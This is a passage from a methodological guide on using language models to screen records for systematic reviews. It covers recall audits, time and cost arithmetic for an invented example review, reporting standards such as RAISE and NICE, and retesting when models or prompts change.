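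Two recent papers question whether recall is the right target. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) argues that studies contribute unequally to a conclusion. A few large trials can dominate a meta-analysis, and searching for more small ones may not change the answer. Its methods stop screening when the evidence found is sufficient for the decision the review will inform. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also accounts for the cost of further screening and how much risk the decision-maker will accept.

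The argument is persuasive for a review that must produce one number, such as the average effect of a drug. It is weaker when the unread studies differ from the others. If the model excludes most studies of older patients, the pooled result may look stable but be wrong for those patients. A review that maps a field or looks for rare side effects also has no single answer that could become stable early.

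### Records that everyone excluded

A team needs an audit even when a person has read every record alongside the model, because nobody verifies the records that both exclude. Statisticians call this *partial verification*, and it is why Figalová and colleagues describe their recall figures as "operational".

Teams often treat such records as correct exclusions, which usually makes recall look too high. The invented model has a true recall of 92%. The next table shows the recall a team would calculate for it if they counted only the relevant records that the person, the model, or both had kept.

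| Of the model's 16 misses, the person also misses | Relevant records the team knows of | Apparent recall of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 (independent errors) | about 196 | 94% |
| 8 | 192 | 96% |
| 16 | 184 | 100% |

The more of the model's mistakes the human checker repeats, the more accurate the model appears. If the checker also rejects every relevant record the model excluded, the model appears perfect, and the team has no sign that it has lost 8% of the relevant records.

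Re-reading only the disagreements cannot correct this. For *ReviewGenie*, an automated reviewing system tested on speech and language disorders, two people screened 1,027 abstracts and compared their decisions with those of a GPT model. To assess the risk of missed studies, the evaluators re-read the 24 abstracts that people had included and the model had excluded, a check that can only raise the model's apparent recall. They decided the model had been right about all 24.

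The bias occasionally makes the model look worse than it is. If the team cannot obtain the full text of an eligible study that the model kept, the study drops out of the calculation and the model gets no credit for finding it. If the team tests a model only afterwards, any relevant record that the model alone keeps has no verified status and may count as a wrong inclusion.

To correct the figure, the team has to read a random sample of the records that both the person and the model excluded, then scale up the number of relevant records it finds to the full set. In the invented review, if the two make independent errors, they both exclude about 8,170 records, of which 3 or 4 are relevant. Supporting 95% recall for the pair would take a sample of about 1,950 records (24%) with no relevant ones in it, because so many records remain unread. A smaller sample can still reveal a shared error. If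 a sample of 400 contains even one relevant record, the person and the model probably both misread the criteria in the same way, and the team should look for that misreading before trusting either of them.

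## When checking costs as much as screening by hand

Labelling a test set, reading the records the model kept, settling disagreements and auditing exclusions all take people's time. In a large search, these checks take far less time than the reading they replace, but in a small one, the team can finish sooner by screening every record itself.

A team can estimate which side it is on with one subtraction:

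hours saved = human reading replaced − setup − reading of kept records − settling of disagreements − audit − extra full texts

Every term is measured in hours of people's time. The model's running time hardly matters, because nobody has to watch it. Labelling the 2,500 test records adds no hours, since somebody would have had to screen them anyway, but having a second expert read them does add hours if the team would otherwise have used one reader.

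### How long one record takes

In their software engineering benchmark, Huotala and colleagues say a person needs about 89 seconds to screen one record, citing their own earlier experiment. In that experiment, reported in *The Promise and Challenges of Using LLMs to Accelerate the Screening Process* (2024), Huotala, Ralph and colleagues asked 13 Master's students and 16 researchers at a Finnish university to screen 20 papers on printed sheets, with a clock in view. The tables in the 2024 paper give 86 seconds for ordinary abstracts, so it is unclear where the 89 comes from, but the difference is too small to matter here.

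They had deliberately picked hard-to-judge papers, so 89 seconds is probably too long for routine screening. Wang and colleagues cite 54 seconds, and the review lead in the gaze study needed just over a minute. In a time study based on a review of vitamin D and falls, Trad (2025) counts 100 records an hour, or 36 seconds each. The calculations below use 89 seconds unless stated otherwise, so a faster reader would gain less from delegating than they suggest.

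### One reader, with and without the model

One person reading all 12,500 records of the invented review needs about 309 hours. If the model screens 10,000 of them and one person does the rest of the work, the total is less than half of that. (Hours in this section are rounded, so some columns are off by one.)

| Task | Records read | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling the test set | 2,500 | 62 |
| Reading the records the model kept | 1,654 | 41 |
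| Auditing 10% of the exclusions | 835 | 21 |
| Setup | none | 20 |
| Total | 4,989 | 143 |

The 20 hours of setup are an assumption. They cover preparing the file, writing and tuning the prompt, and checking that the output is complete. A team that has done this before might need half as long, and one that has never used an API could need much longer.

Delegation with the light audit therefore saves 166 hours, or 54%. The strict audit, which can support a claim of 95% recall, requires checking 2,160 exclusions instead of 835. This raises the total to 176 hours and cuts the saving to 133. Having a second expert label the test set adds 62 hours, which reduces the saving to 104 hours with the light audit and 71 with the strict one.

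These totals assume that nothing goes wrong. The invented model would almost certainly fail the strict audit, and the team would have spent 53 hours learning that it needs to fix the screening. A second audit of the same size would bring the total to about 230 hours, not counting the time needed to fix the screening.

Reading only the records the model kept saves hours but misses more relevant studies. An assistant with a recall of 0.78 who reads all 10,000 records misses 44 of the 200 relevant ones. If the same assistant reads only what the model kept, recall falls to 0.92 × 0.78, or 72%, and the review misses 56.

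### Two readers

The next table shows the same comparison for a team that would normally use two people. The assumptions are the light audit, a recall of 0.78 for each assistant, independent errors, and a correct decision whenever someone settles a disagreement.

| Hours spent on | Two people, no model | Model first, then two people | One person beside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling 2,500 records twice | 124 | 124 | 124 |
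| Reading the other records | 494 | 82 | 247 |
| Settling disagreements | 14 | 7 | 39 |
| Audit | 0 | 41 | 20 |
| Setup | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 632 | 273 | 450 |
| Relevant records missed, of 200 | 10 | 25 | 3 or 4 |

Letting the model screen first saves the most time, 359 hours, but misses more than twice as many relevant records as two people would. Having one person screen alongside the model saves about half as much time, 182 hours, but misses the fewest relevant records. This second approach is the better choice for a review that would otherwise have used two readers, provided the person and the model mostly miss different records.

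The comparison puts the model at a slight disadvantage because the first column does not include an audit. In the hours spent auditing the model, a team gathers evidence about missed studies that ordinary double screening never produces.

### What false inclusions cost at full text

So far, somebody has read the abstract of every record the model kept before anyone opened the full text. Skipping that step would save 41 hours of abstract reading, but it would send all 1,470 irrelevant records the model kept to full-text reading. A person who screened every record by hand and excluded 98% of the irrelevant ones would have let through 196.

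At seven minutes each, the 1,274 additional full texts take 149 hours. The saving for a single reader falls from 166 hours to 58. At 15 minutes each, the time Trad's team allows for a full text, delegation would take 112 hours longer than screening by hand.

When the model works beside a person, checking can also use up most of the time saved. The assistant excludes about 1,480 records that the model keeps, and a colleague can settle those from the abstracts in 37 hours. But reading the full texts of the 1,440 or so that are irrelevant would take 168 of the 182 hours saved.

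### The break-even point

Of every 100 records the model screens in the invented review, people still read about 17 that it kept and 8 from the audit. They skip the other 75. Skipping them saves 0.751 × 89, or about 67 seconds for each record the model screens. The number of records at which delegation starts to pay is the setup time divided by that saving:

20 hours / 67 seconds = 72,000 / 67 ≈ 1,100 records

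Including the 2,500 test records, that means a search of about 3,600 records. The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. For a reader who needs only 36 seconds per record, it is about 2,700 machine-screened records. If a single-reader team adds a second expert to label the test set, the extra 62 hours raise it to about 4,400.

The strict audit also raises the break-even point. With the first set of assumptions, a team that wants to support a claim of 95% recall breaks even at about 2,600 machine-screened records. In smaller reviews, the team has to check a larger share of the exclusions, because fewer missed records would bring recall below the target.

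### Why small reviews cannot afford strict proof

Suppose the model screens 1,000 records, 20 of them relevant, and keeps 18 of the 20 along with 147 irrelevant ones. One missed record would put recall at 18 / 19, or 94.7%, so an audit must rule out any misses to support 95% recall. The audit formula then requires checking a random 95% of the 835 exclusions, or 793 records.

People would then have read 958 of the 1,000 records. They would have saved about an hour of reading after spending 20 hours on setup, and the audit would almost certainly have found at least one of the two missed records. If a better model had kept 19 or all 20 of the relevant records, the audit would have had to rule out two misses instead of one. People would still have had to read 78% of the excluded records, and would have saved only something less than five hours.

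A light audit is manageable here but shows very little about recall. If the team reads 10% of the 835 exclusions and finds nothing relevant, it can be 95% confident only that recall is above about 40%. Human screening is better for a review of this size, with the model used at most as an extra check on the screeners.

### Which factor changes the result most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for the 10,000 machine-screened records, with one reader and 20 hours of setup. The strict audit is sized for 95% recall except in the last two rows.

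| Assumption | Hours saved, 10% audit | Hours saved, strict audit |
|---|---|---|
| Invented review as it stands | 166 | 133 |
| Prevalence 0.5% instead of 2% | 168 | 57 |
| Prevalence 5% | 161 | 158 |
| Specificity 70% instead of 85% | 133 | 106 |
| Specificity 95% | 187 | 151 |
| 36 seconds per record instead of 89 | 55 | 42 |
| Recall target 90% instead of 95% | 166 | 159 |
| Recall target 99% | 166 | 26 |

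With the light audit, reading speed matters most. Prevalence has little effect, because a 10% sample takes the same time to check whether or not the results are conclusive.

With the strict audit, the recall target has the largest effect. Raising it from 95% to 99% leaves 26 of the 133 hours saved, since the team would have to read 78% of the exclusions. Sandner, Fontana and colleagues report in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening* that Cochrane requires 99% recall from tools that replace human screening. None of the 14 approaches they compared, all from before mid-2024, reached that level consistently.

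Low prevalence is the other big reason a strict audit takes so much work. At 0.5%, the 10,000 records contain only 50 relevant ones, so the audit has to rule out three misses instead of ten.

Specificity matters less than any of these, though it gets a lot of attention in comparisons of models. Raising it from 85% to 95% saves about 20 more hours.

Updating a review can spread the setup time over several runs. For a review that gains 1,000 new records a year for ten years, delegation with the light audit and 20 hours of setup every year takes about 14 hours more in total than screening by hand. If the team can reuse its prompt and program, and needs only two hours of checking in place of the setup in each later year, delegation saves about 148 hours.

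The team still cannot strictly prove its recall for any one year, but it can pool the audits. If it reads a random 26% of the exclusions every year for ten years and never finds a relevant record, it can support 95% recall for the ten years together, although poor recall in one year could go undetected.

### What the model itself costs

Providers charge by the token, a word or a fragment of one, with separate prices for the text they receive and the text the model writes. Huotala and colleagues list prices from September 2026 and the average cost of screening their sample of 1,726 records. Scaled up to 10,000 records, their costs are:

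| Model | Price per million tokens, received / written | Cost per 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5.00 / $25.00 | about $380 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 / $30.00 | about $250 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 / $12.00 | about $130 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.435 / $0.87 | about $80 |
| GLM 5.1 | $1.05 / $3.50 | about $70 |

These models' output was longer because they answered every criterion separately, but low reasoning effort shortened it for most of them. The slowest model, Kimi K2.6, took more than 226 seconds on one record in twenty, well over twice as long as a person needs. This delay matters little when a program sends many records at once.

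Sciurti and colleagues spent far less, paying between $0.14 and $1.93 per review to run GPT-4o mini on three reviews with 1,757 to 21,116 records, or roughly a dollar per 10,000 records. They kept costs down by limiting each answer to a single token, a rating from 0 to 100. The largest review took about 42 minutes. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B ran on the team's own computer without usage fees and took between three and just over four hours for the same records.

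The dollars saved could easily cost hours later, because a one-token answer gives no clue to the cause of a false exclusion.

At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, the 166 hours saved in the invented review are worth about $5,000. Screening each record once would cost only a small part of that, even with the most expensive model in the table. Ten runs per record, as in Vembye's voting test, would cost about $3,800 with Claude Opus 4.7, three quarters of the saving, and $700 with GLM 5.1.

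### What published savings leave out

Many papers report a "workload reduction" that doesn't measure hours. Sandner and colleagues define it as the share of records that the model excludes. By that measure, the invented model saves 83% of the work, but it saves a single reader 54% of the hours with the light audit and 43% with the strict one.

The definition also counts every false exclusion as work saved, so a model can improve its score by missing relevant studies. Sandner and colleagues recognise this danger and put sensitivity first, but they also hold that any workload reduction improves on manual screening, which is not true for a review below the break-even point.

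Sciurti and colleagues use a stricter measure of workload saving that counts only correct exclusions, but it can still be high when many relevant records are missed. In their review of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, GPT-4o mini had a workload saving of 89% at a threshold of 50, but it missed about 82 of the 322 records that people had kept on title and abstract. It also kept about 2,260 records, which would take one person about 56 hours to read at 89 seconds each. The published cost of $1.93 doesn't include that reading or the time spent on prompts. The team also didn't need to label test records, because the three reviews were already finished.

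Trad's team reports the most striking saving, 95.5%. GPT-4 screened 14,439 records and kept 3,298, then screened the full texts of those and kept 78. All 20 studies in the finished review were among the 78. The hours add up like this:

| Step | By hand | With GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Titles and abstracts | 144.4 | 2 |
| Full texts | 420 | 4 |
| Human reading of the last 78 papers | none | 19.5 |
| Total | 564.4 | 25.5 |

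The team estimated the hours in the "by hand" column from the pace of one reviewer, who screened about 100 records an hour, allowing another 15 minutes for each of 1,680 full texts. The estimates cover only one reader, so double screening would have taken longer.

The time reported for GPT-4 screening leaves out several tasks. Trad excludes the time to obtain PDFs on the grounds that every method needs them, but screening with GPT-4 required 3,298 PDFs and human screening only 1,680. If each takes an assumed three minutes to find and download, the 1,618 additional papers add 81 hours, three times the reported total. Trad also omits the time for writing the prompts and for any audit of the exclusions. Finding all 20 studies is encouraging but compatible with a true recall of 86%.

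About three quarters of the saving comes from the full texts. If the team had used GPT-4 only for titles and abstracts and had people read the full text of everything it kept, that reading would have taken 825 hours instead of 420, and using GPT-4 would have added far more work than it removed.

Having a person screen the 3,298 kept abstracts first would have taken less time. That screening takes 33 hours at the team's pace. With 11 hours for a 10% audit and 20 for setup, title and abstract screening would have taken about 64 hours instead of 144, a saving of 56%, which is close to the figure for the invented review.

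Trad's team also tested Rayyan, an older screening tool that learns from a reviewer's decisions, and these time figures do include the labelling and the later reading. One reviewer spent 20 hours labelling 2,000 records. Reading everything Rayyan then rated "undecided" or higher brought the total to 54.7 hours, 62% less than screening by hand, but missed one of the 20 studies. A more cautious cut-off missed none and took 81.3 hours in total, 44% less than by hand. HEDCO's estimate that its score bands halved manual screening falls in the same range.

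### How rarely anyone uses a clock

*Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues) reviewed 222 evaluations of AI tools, 137 of which covered title and abstract screening. Only nine of the 222 (4.1%) reported any result about time or workload. Presumably even fewer timed people through a whole delegated workflow, since "workload" often means a share of records rather than time. The database search ended in February 2025, so newer studies could report these results more often.

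None of these studies seems to have timed the whole process, from the first draft of the prompt to the last audited exclusion. Figalová and colleagues came closer than most, but their timings rest partly on estimates and do not cover an audit. Until a study times all of it, a team would do better to time its own readers on the test set and use that figure in its estimate of the work.

In a 2024 experiment, Huotala and colleagues timed people screening abstracts that ChatGPT had rewritten in simpler language. People still made every decision. They took about 10 seconds less per record than with the original abstracts, and their accuracy stayed at 69%. Over 12,500 records, that would save roughly 34 hours. However, they wrongly included three of the ten irrelevant papers much more often when they read the simplified abstracts, so simplifying could also add full texts to read.

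### Gains other than fewer hours

People who favour delegation can reply that saving hours is the wrong goal, because a team could spend the same hours and miss fewer studies or search more widely.

In theory, the first option recovers missed records faster than a second assistant would. An assistant screening alone with a recall of 0.78 finds 156 of the 200 relevant records. Adding the model as second screener takes 20 hours to set up and 37 hours to settle the records that only the model kept. It recovers 40 more relevant records if errors are independent, or 36 if the assistant also misses half of those the model misses, which is about an hour and a half per record. A second assistant would need 247 hours to recover 34, or about seven hours per record. The model's advantage shrinks if whoever settles the disagreements fails to recognise some of the relevant records, or if the team has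 to label its test set twice.

The team could use the 166 hours saved to broaden the search and screen about 27,000 more records with the model, including the time people need to read what it keeps and do a 10% audit. The team could then screen almost 40,000 records in the time one person needs to read 12,500. The model loses 16 relevant records from the original 10,000, so the extra records would have to include at least 18 relevant ones, about one in 1,500, to make up for the loss. Whether they do depends on how narrow the first search was. If it was thorough, it may already have found nearly all the relevant records, leaving few among the extra 27,000.

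So far, both replies are supported only by arithmetic. Sciurti and colleagues, like Trad, tested their models on the records of finished reviews, so their tests cannot show what a wider search would have added or which relevant studies the original reviewers missed.

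## Reporting the delegation and repeating the tests when something changes

Readers of a finished review can't tell which records a model excluded, or how anyone checked it, unless the authors tell them. In November 2025, four organisations that publish systematic reviews and similar research agreed on what authors must disclose. They were Cochrane, JBI, the Campbell Collaboration and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) set out the rules in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, which appeared in four journals at once. Authors may use AI on these conditions:

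- They remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI.
- They can show that AI does not compromise the review's rigour or integrity.
- People oversee the AI.
- They report any use in which AI makes or suggests judgements.

Whether a study is eligible is one of those judgements, so authors have to report using a model to screen records, even if a person only used its output as advice. They generally don't have to report using one to help with spelling or grammar.

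Flemyng and colleagues want the report to give the tool's name, version and dates of use, the steps it affected, the evidence that it works well enough for the review, its limitations, and any interest the authors have in it. They also ask authors to publish prompts, outputs, data and code where practical, and to put the plan in the review's protocol. If the protocol states the screening threshold and recall target, the team cannot quietly relax them after a bad test.

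### The RAISE recommendations

These conditions come from RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations by more than 30 authors. Nine of the 13 people who signed the joint statement also helped write RAISE, so their support for it is not independent.

A team should record which version of RAISE it followed, because RAISE changes often. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, report that it was a single paper in September 2024 and three papers in summer 2025. By spring 2026, the group had updated the three papers twice and submitted them to a journal. Under the joint statement, which refers to version 2.1 as still in development, authors should use the newest version.

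The third RAISE paper covers choosing a tool. Reviewers consider the tool's purpose, the data behind it, its validation, the skills it requires and its terms of use, then decide whether to proceed, proceed with mitigations or stop. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz list reasons to stop, such as no way to audit the output, or terms that let the provider train on uploaded content with no opt-out.

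Flemyng writes in *Right tool, right job* that every tool built on a language model currently falls under "proceed with mitigations". The team must either have people check that the output is right (verification) or test whether the tool performs well enough on this particular review (validation). Thomas and Hair put all uses of AI in screening under validation. RAISE therefore expects a local test, and a team cannot replace it by citing good results from somebody else's review.

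### What "human oversight" leaves open

None of this guidance specifies how many records a person must read. Flemyng describes oversight as a conscious, justified decision to use AI, and considers this condition met if the authors have met the other three conditions. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* interprets the April 2026 version of RAISE as allowing a team to use screening decisions without checking them all, if validation within the review finds them adequate. Nested Knowledge sells screening software and benefits from this interpretation, but the interpretation is consistent with Flemyng's choice between verification and validation.

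In the invented review, one team might have a person read all 10,000 records alongside the model. Another might read the 1,654 records that the model kept and audit 835 of those it excluded, and a third might read only the 1,654. All three could write that they used AI "with human oversight". Cochrane at least asks authors, in its newer disclosure template, to describe the steps they took to review, verify or override the output. The template in the joint statement did not include this request.

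Requiring every team to audit the same number of records would not work well, because the audit a team needs depends on its recall target and on how many relevant records it has found. A required recall, with an interval, would be more useful, but nobody has agreed on one. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) asked 92 people in June 2025 what they expected. The summary figures for expected recall in AI-assisted screening ranged from 85% to 92.5%, and some respondents were unsure what recall meant.

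Cochrane has set thresholds for dropping screening tools from CESAR, a study that compares AI tools with ordinary methods in about 15 review updates. It will stop testing a tool if measured recall falls below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% interval is below 95%. The invented model, with 92% recall and an interval that reaches 97%, would stay in the study without having shown 95% recall. A tool that found 9 of 10 relevant records would also stay in, although its true recall could be as low as about 60%. The thresholds are meant to remove bad tools, so a review team that borrows them can't take a pass as evidence that a tool is good. Cochrane expects results in late 2026.

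### What health technology agencies expect

Health technology agencies assess which treatments are worth paying for, and many of the reviews they receive come from manufacturers. NICE (2024), the agency for England, sets out its position on AI in such evidence in *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, last reviewed in August 2024. NICE holds that AI should augment human involvement, not replace it. Anyone submitting evidence must declare the use of AI, explain why they chose it, describe the human input and remain accountable for the content. NICE also expects careful validation, with the results presented, and wants to be told beforehand about plans to use AI.

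NICE's *How this position statement was developed* says that screening with prompted language models may help, but that mentioning it is not an endorsement. Using a model alongside a person who reads every record fits the principle comfortably. It is much less clear whether NICE would accept the exclusion of records that no person has read, so a team planning this should ask NICE first.

Canada's Drug Agency (2025) built its statement on NICE's. The agency wants AI used judiciously, and only where it is suitable, complies with Canadian regulations and adds value. It published further guidance in July 2026. According to the law firm Smart & Biggar's summary, that guidance covers extracting data from sources such as unstructured records to produce real-world evidence, which is a different task from screening.

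### Reporting checklists and their status

Most systematic reviewers report their methods according to PRISMA 2020, which already covers automation tools. Holst (2025) proposed a more detailed checklist, PRISMA-trAIce, in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*. Despite its name, the checklist is not an official PRISMA extension. In a letter titled *PRISMA-trAIce*, Moher (2026) and four other members of the PRISMA Executive declined to endorse it because its developers did not follow the group's process and gave little information on how they chose the items. Holst's team had already described the checklist as an adaptation and not the product of a formal consensus.

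The PRISMA Executive is preparing official guidance on AI but had not published it when the letter came out in August 2026. Until it is published, authors can follow PRISMA 2020 and the joint statement. PRISMA-trAIce may still help them notice something they forgot to report, but they shouldn't cite it as a PRISMA standard. Health economists also have ELEVATE-GenAI, a November 2025 checklist for any study in their field that uses a language model.

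### A model methods paragraph

Suppose that the team reviewing school gardening programmes let the model screen first and audited 10% of its exclusions. It could write:

> We used a language model ([name and exact version]) to exclude records during title and abstract screening. We called it through [provider]'s API on 3 August 2026, one record per call. Supplement 1 contains the full prompt and settings. Our search found 12,500 records. Two reviewers independently labelled a random 2,500 without seeing any model output and found 50 relevant records. The model kept 46 of these (recall 92%, 95% interval 81% to 97%). We had fixed the prompt and threshold before this test, using other records. The model then screened the remaining 10,000 records, and we kept the 1,654 to which it gave a probability of at least 0.3. Two reviewers independently read these titles and abstracts, settled disagreements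 with a third reviewer, and judged 184 relevant. Two reviewers who did not know the model's decisions also read a random 835 of its 8,346 exclusions, mixed with records it had kept, and found none relevant. This result is compatible with up to 28 missed records, so recall in the full run may have been as low as 87%. No person read the other 7,511 exclusions. Reviewers made every decision on full texts. We have no financial or other interest in the model or its provider. The prompts, raw answers and labels are in [repository].

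The run in this example lost 16 relevant records, but by chance none of them fell in the team's sample, so the team has no way of knowing about the loss. If the team had written only "an audit found no errors", readers would probably have assumed that almost nothing was missing.

Authors will be most tempted to leave out the sentence about the 7,511 exclusions. The model made the final decision on every record that nobody read, so "Reviewers made all final decisions" would be false, though it would sound better. If a person had also screened all 10,000 records, the paragraph would instead give the rule for combining that person's decisions with the model's, the number of records both excluded, and the result of auditing those exclusions.

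### A living review screened with GPT-4o

A disclosure describes one run, but teams often want to reuse a prompt when new studies appear. Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt could be reused this way in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*. They used their living review of whether drugs that act on dopamine relieve anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, in people with depression. Human reviewers had already screened the original search and two updates, so the team could compare GPT-4o's decisions with theirs.

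The team randomly selected 1,045 of the 12,984 records from the original search to develop the prompt, starting with 45 and then adding batches of 200. They deliberately included 50 relevant records in the first of these batches because relevant records were rare. They revised the prompt on 50 records at a time until GPT-4o found every relevant one or further changes stopped helping.

The final prompt consisted mostly of true-or-false questions about reasons to exclude a record, such as whether the study was not a randomised trial. The revisions that had helped were telling the model when to return "TRUE", naming specific drugs, and phrasing criteria as direct questions.

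The team then finalized the prompt and applied it to the other 11,939 records and the two updates. GPT-4o judged only 10,788 of those 11,939 records, because the rest had no abstract and would have been left for people to screen.

| Search | Records | Kept by people on title and abstract | Of those, kept by GPT-4o | Finally included | Of those, kept by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without the development records | 11,939 | 290 | 265 (91%) | 60 | 60 |
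| First update | 167 | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 | 1 |
| Second update | 334 | 12 | 7 (58%) | 2 | 2 |

GPT-4o found every study that people finally included, but its recall of the records they had kept on title and abstract ranged from 58% to 100%. These results are compatible because the first measures recovery of the included studies, while the second measures agreement with people's screening decisions. In the second update, all five records counted as wrongly excluded turned out to be ineligible, so excluding them would have saved a little reading.

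In the original search, GPT-4o found all 60 eligible studies, so the team can be 95% confident that it would recover more than 95% of eligible studies like these. The updates provide almost no evidence about recovery because they contained only three eligible studies in total. A model that recovers half of eligible studies would find all three one time in eight.

The 58% also deserves attention, despite the perfect recovery. If GPT-4o had still been missing 25 in 290, as in the original search, the chance of missing five or more out of 12 would be well under 1%, so something had probably changed. People may have become more cautious about excluding borderline records, or the newer abstracts may have differed from those used to develop the prompt. Homiar and colleagues warn of "scope drift", when the focus or vocabulary of eligible research changes, but they did not establish whether it happened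 here. With only two eligible studies, reviewers could easily have missed a decline in the prompt's performance.

When the team ran 50 random records through the model ten times, the reasons for exclusion sometimes changed but the decisions did not. Ten runs on 73 studies that people had included produced one wrong exclusion in 730 answers. The model had the most trouble with very short abstracts, and the team recommends that people screen any under about 20 words.

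In the simulation, GPT-4o saved 66% of the screening for the original search, after counting the development records, and 79% and 86% for the two updates. But the updates were small, so it would have spared people only 418 records across both, or about 10 hours of reading at 89 seconds each. The team estimates that it spent 30 to 40 hours on the prompt. Nearly all of the possible saving was in the original search, which people had already screened by hand. The prompt would save more time than it took to develop only over many more updates, or if people could reuse it for a similar review.

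The paper also shows how easily a model's version can go unreported. It gives "V.2024-02-01" for GPT-4o, but OpenAI did not release GPT-4o until May 2024. The date presumably identifies a version of Azure's programming interface, so a team trying to repeat the study could not tell which version of GPT-4o the study used.

### What should prompt a new test

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt, criteria and records. If any of these changes, the old result may no longer hold:

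| Change | What can go wrong | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider changes or retires the model | The new model is stricter or reads a criterion differently | Run the new model on the labelled test records before using it |
| The team edits the prompt, settings or threshold | A fix for one error causes others | Test on records that played no part in the edit |
| The team alters the criteria | Old labels and old exclusions are out of date | Relabel the affected test records, retest, and rescreen earlier exclusions |
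| The team adds a database | Its records are shorter, in other languages or on other kinds of study | Label a random sample from that database |
| The team updates the search | New studies use new terms or methods | Label a random sample of the new records, or have a person read them all |

Recall can fall when a team switches to a newer model. In the TiAb tests, for example, it was about seven percentage points lower with Gemini 3.8 Flash than with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Model changes are the easiest to underestimate because people expect newer models to be better. If a provider withdraws a model halfway through a run, testing the replacement and using it to rescreen every record is usually simplest. The calls cost little, and otherwise the team has to report two models with different error rates and say which records each one screened.

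Search updates are often too small to test the model on. A random sample of the 334 records in Homiar and colleagues' second update would have contained only a few relevant ones. For an update of that size, the safest option is for a person to read every title and abstract, which takes about eight hours, with the model as second screener.

### A small set of labelled records to rerun

A team can catch the worst failures by rescreening a fixed set of labelled records whenever the model or software changes, and before each update. The invented team could use the 50 relevant records from its local test and 150 random irrelevant ones. Even with Claude Opus 4.7, the most expensive model in the price comparison above, 200 calls would cost less than $10.

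The team should run the set several times with the original model to see how many decisions change between runs. After a change, it should compare the old and new decisions record by record. Suppose the new model excludes five relevant records that the old one kept, and keeps none that the old one excluded. If the two models were equally good, each changed decision would be equally likely to go either way, and all five would be losses only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), which is reason enough to stop and investigate.

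The 150 irrelevant records show whether the team should expect extra work. If specificity fell from 85% to 70%, the model would keep about 45 of them instead of 22 or 23, and the team would see the drop before having to read hundreds of additional abstracts.

Smaller losses of recall will often go unnoticed. If recall fell from 92% to 87%, the model would miss two or three more of the 50 relevant records, which could easily be chance, but it would miss about 10 more relevant records in a full run on 10,000. The drop between the two Gemini models would mean three or four more missed records out of 50. It makes sense to treat even a loss of three as a reason to label more records.

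The set also cannot reveal problems with kinds of records it does not contain. If new studies of school gardening describe "hydroponic towers" and never mention a garden, the model could exclude all of them and still get the same score on the old records. Reviewers can detect this only by labelling new records. For the same reason, a good result on the set does not show how well the model screens records from a newly added database. If the criteria change, the set cannot be used until someone relabels it.

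Reusing the set also gradually weakens it as a test, because records the team has used to edit the prompt or choose between models become tuning records.

Publishing the labels can also make the test set unreliable. The joint statement encourages authors to share their data, but a provider may later train a model on the published labels, and that model could then do well on the set because the answers were in its training data. A team that runs a living review can withhold the labels for these 200 records until the review ends and explain in its disclosure why they are missing.
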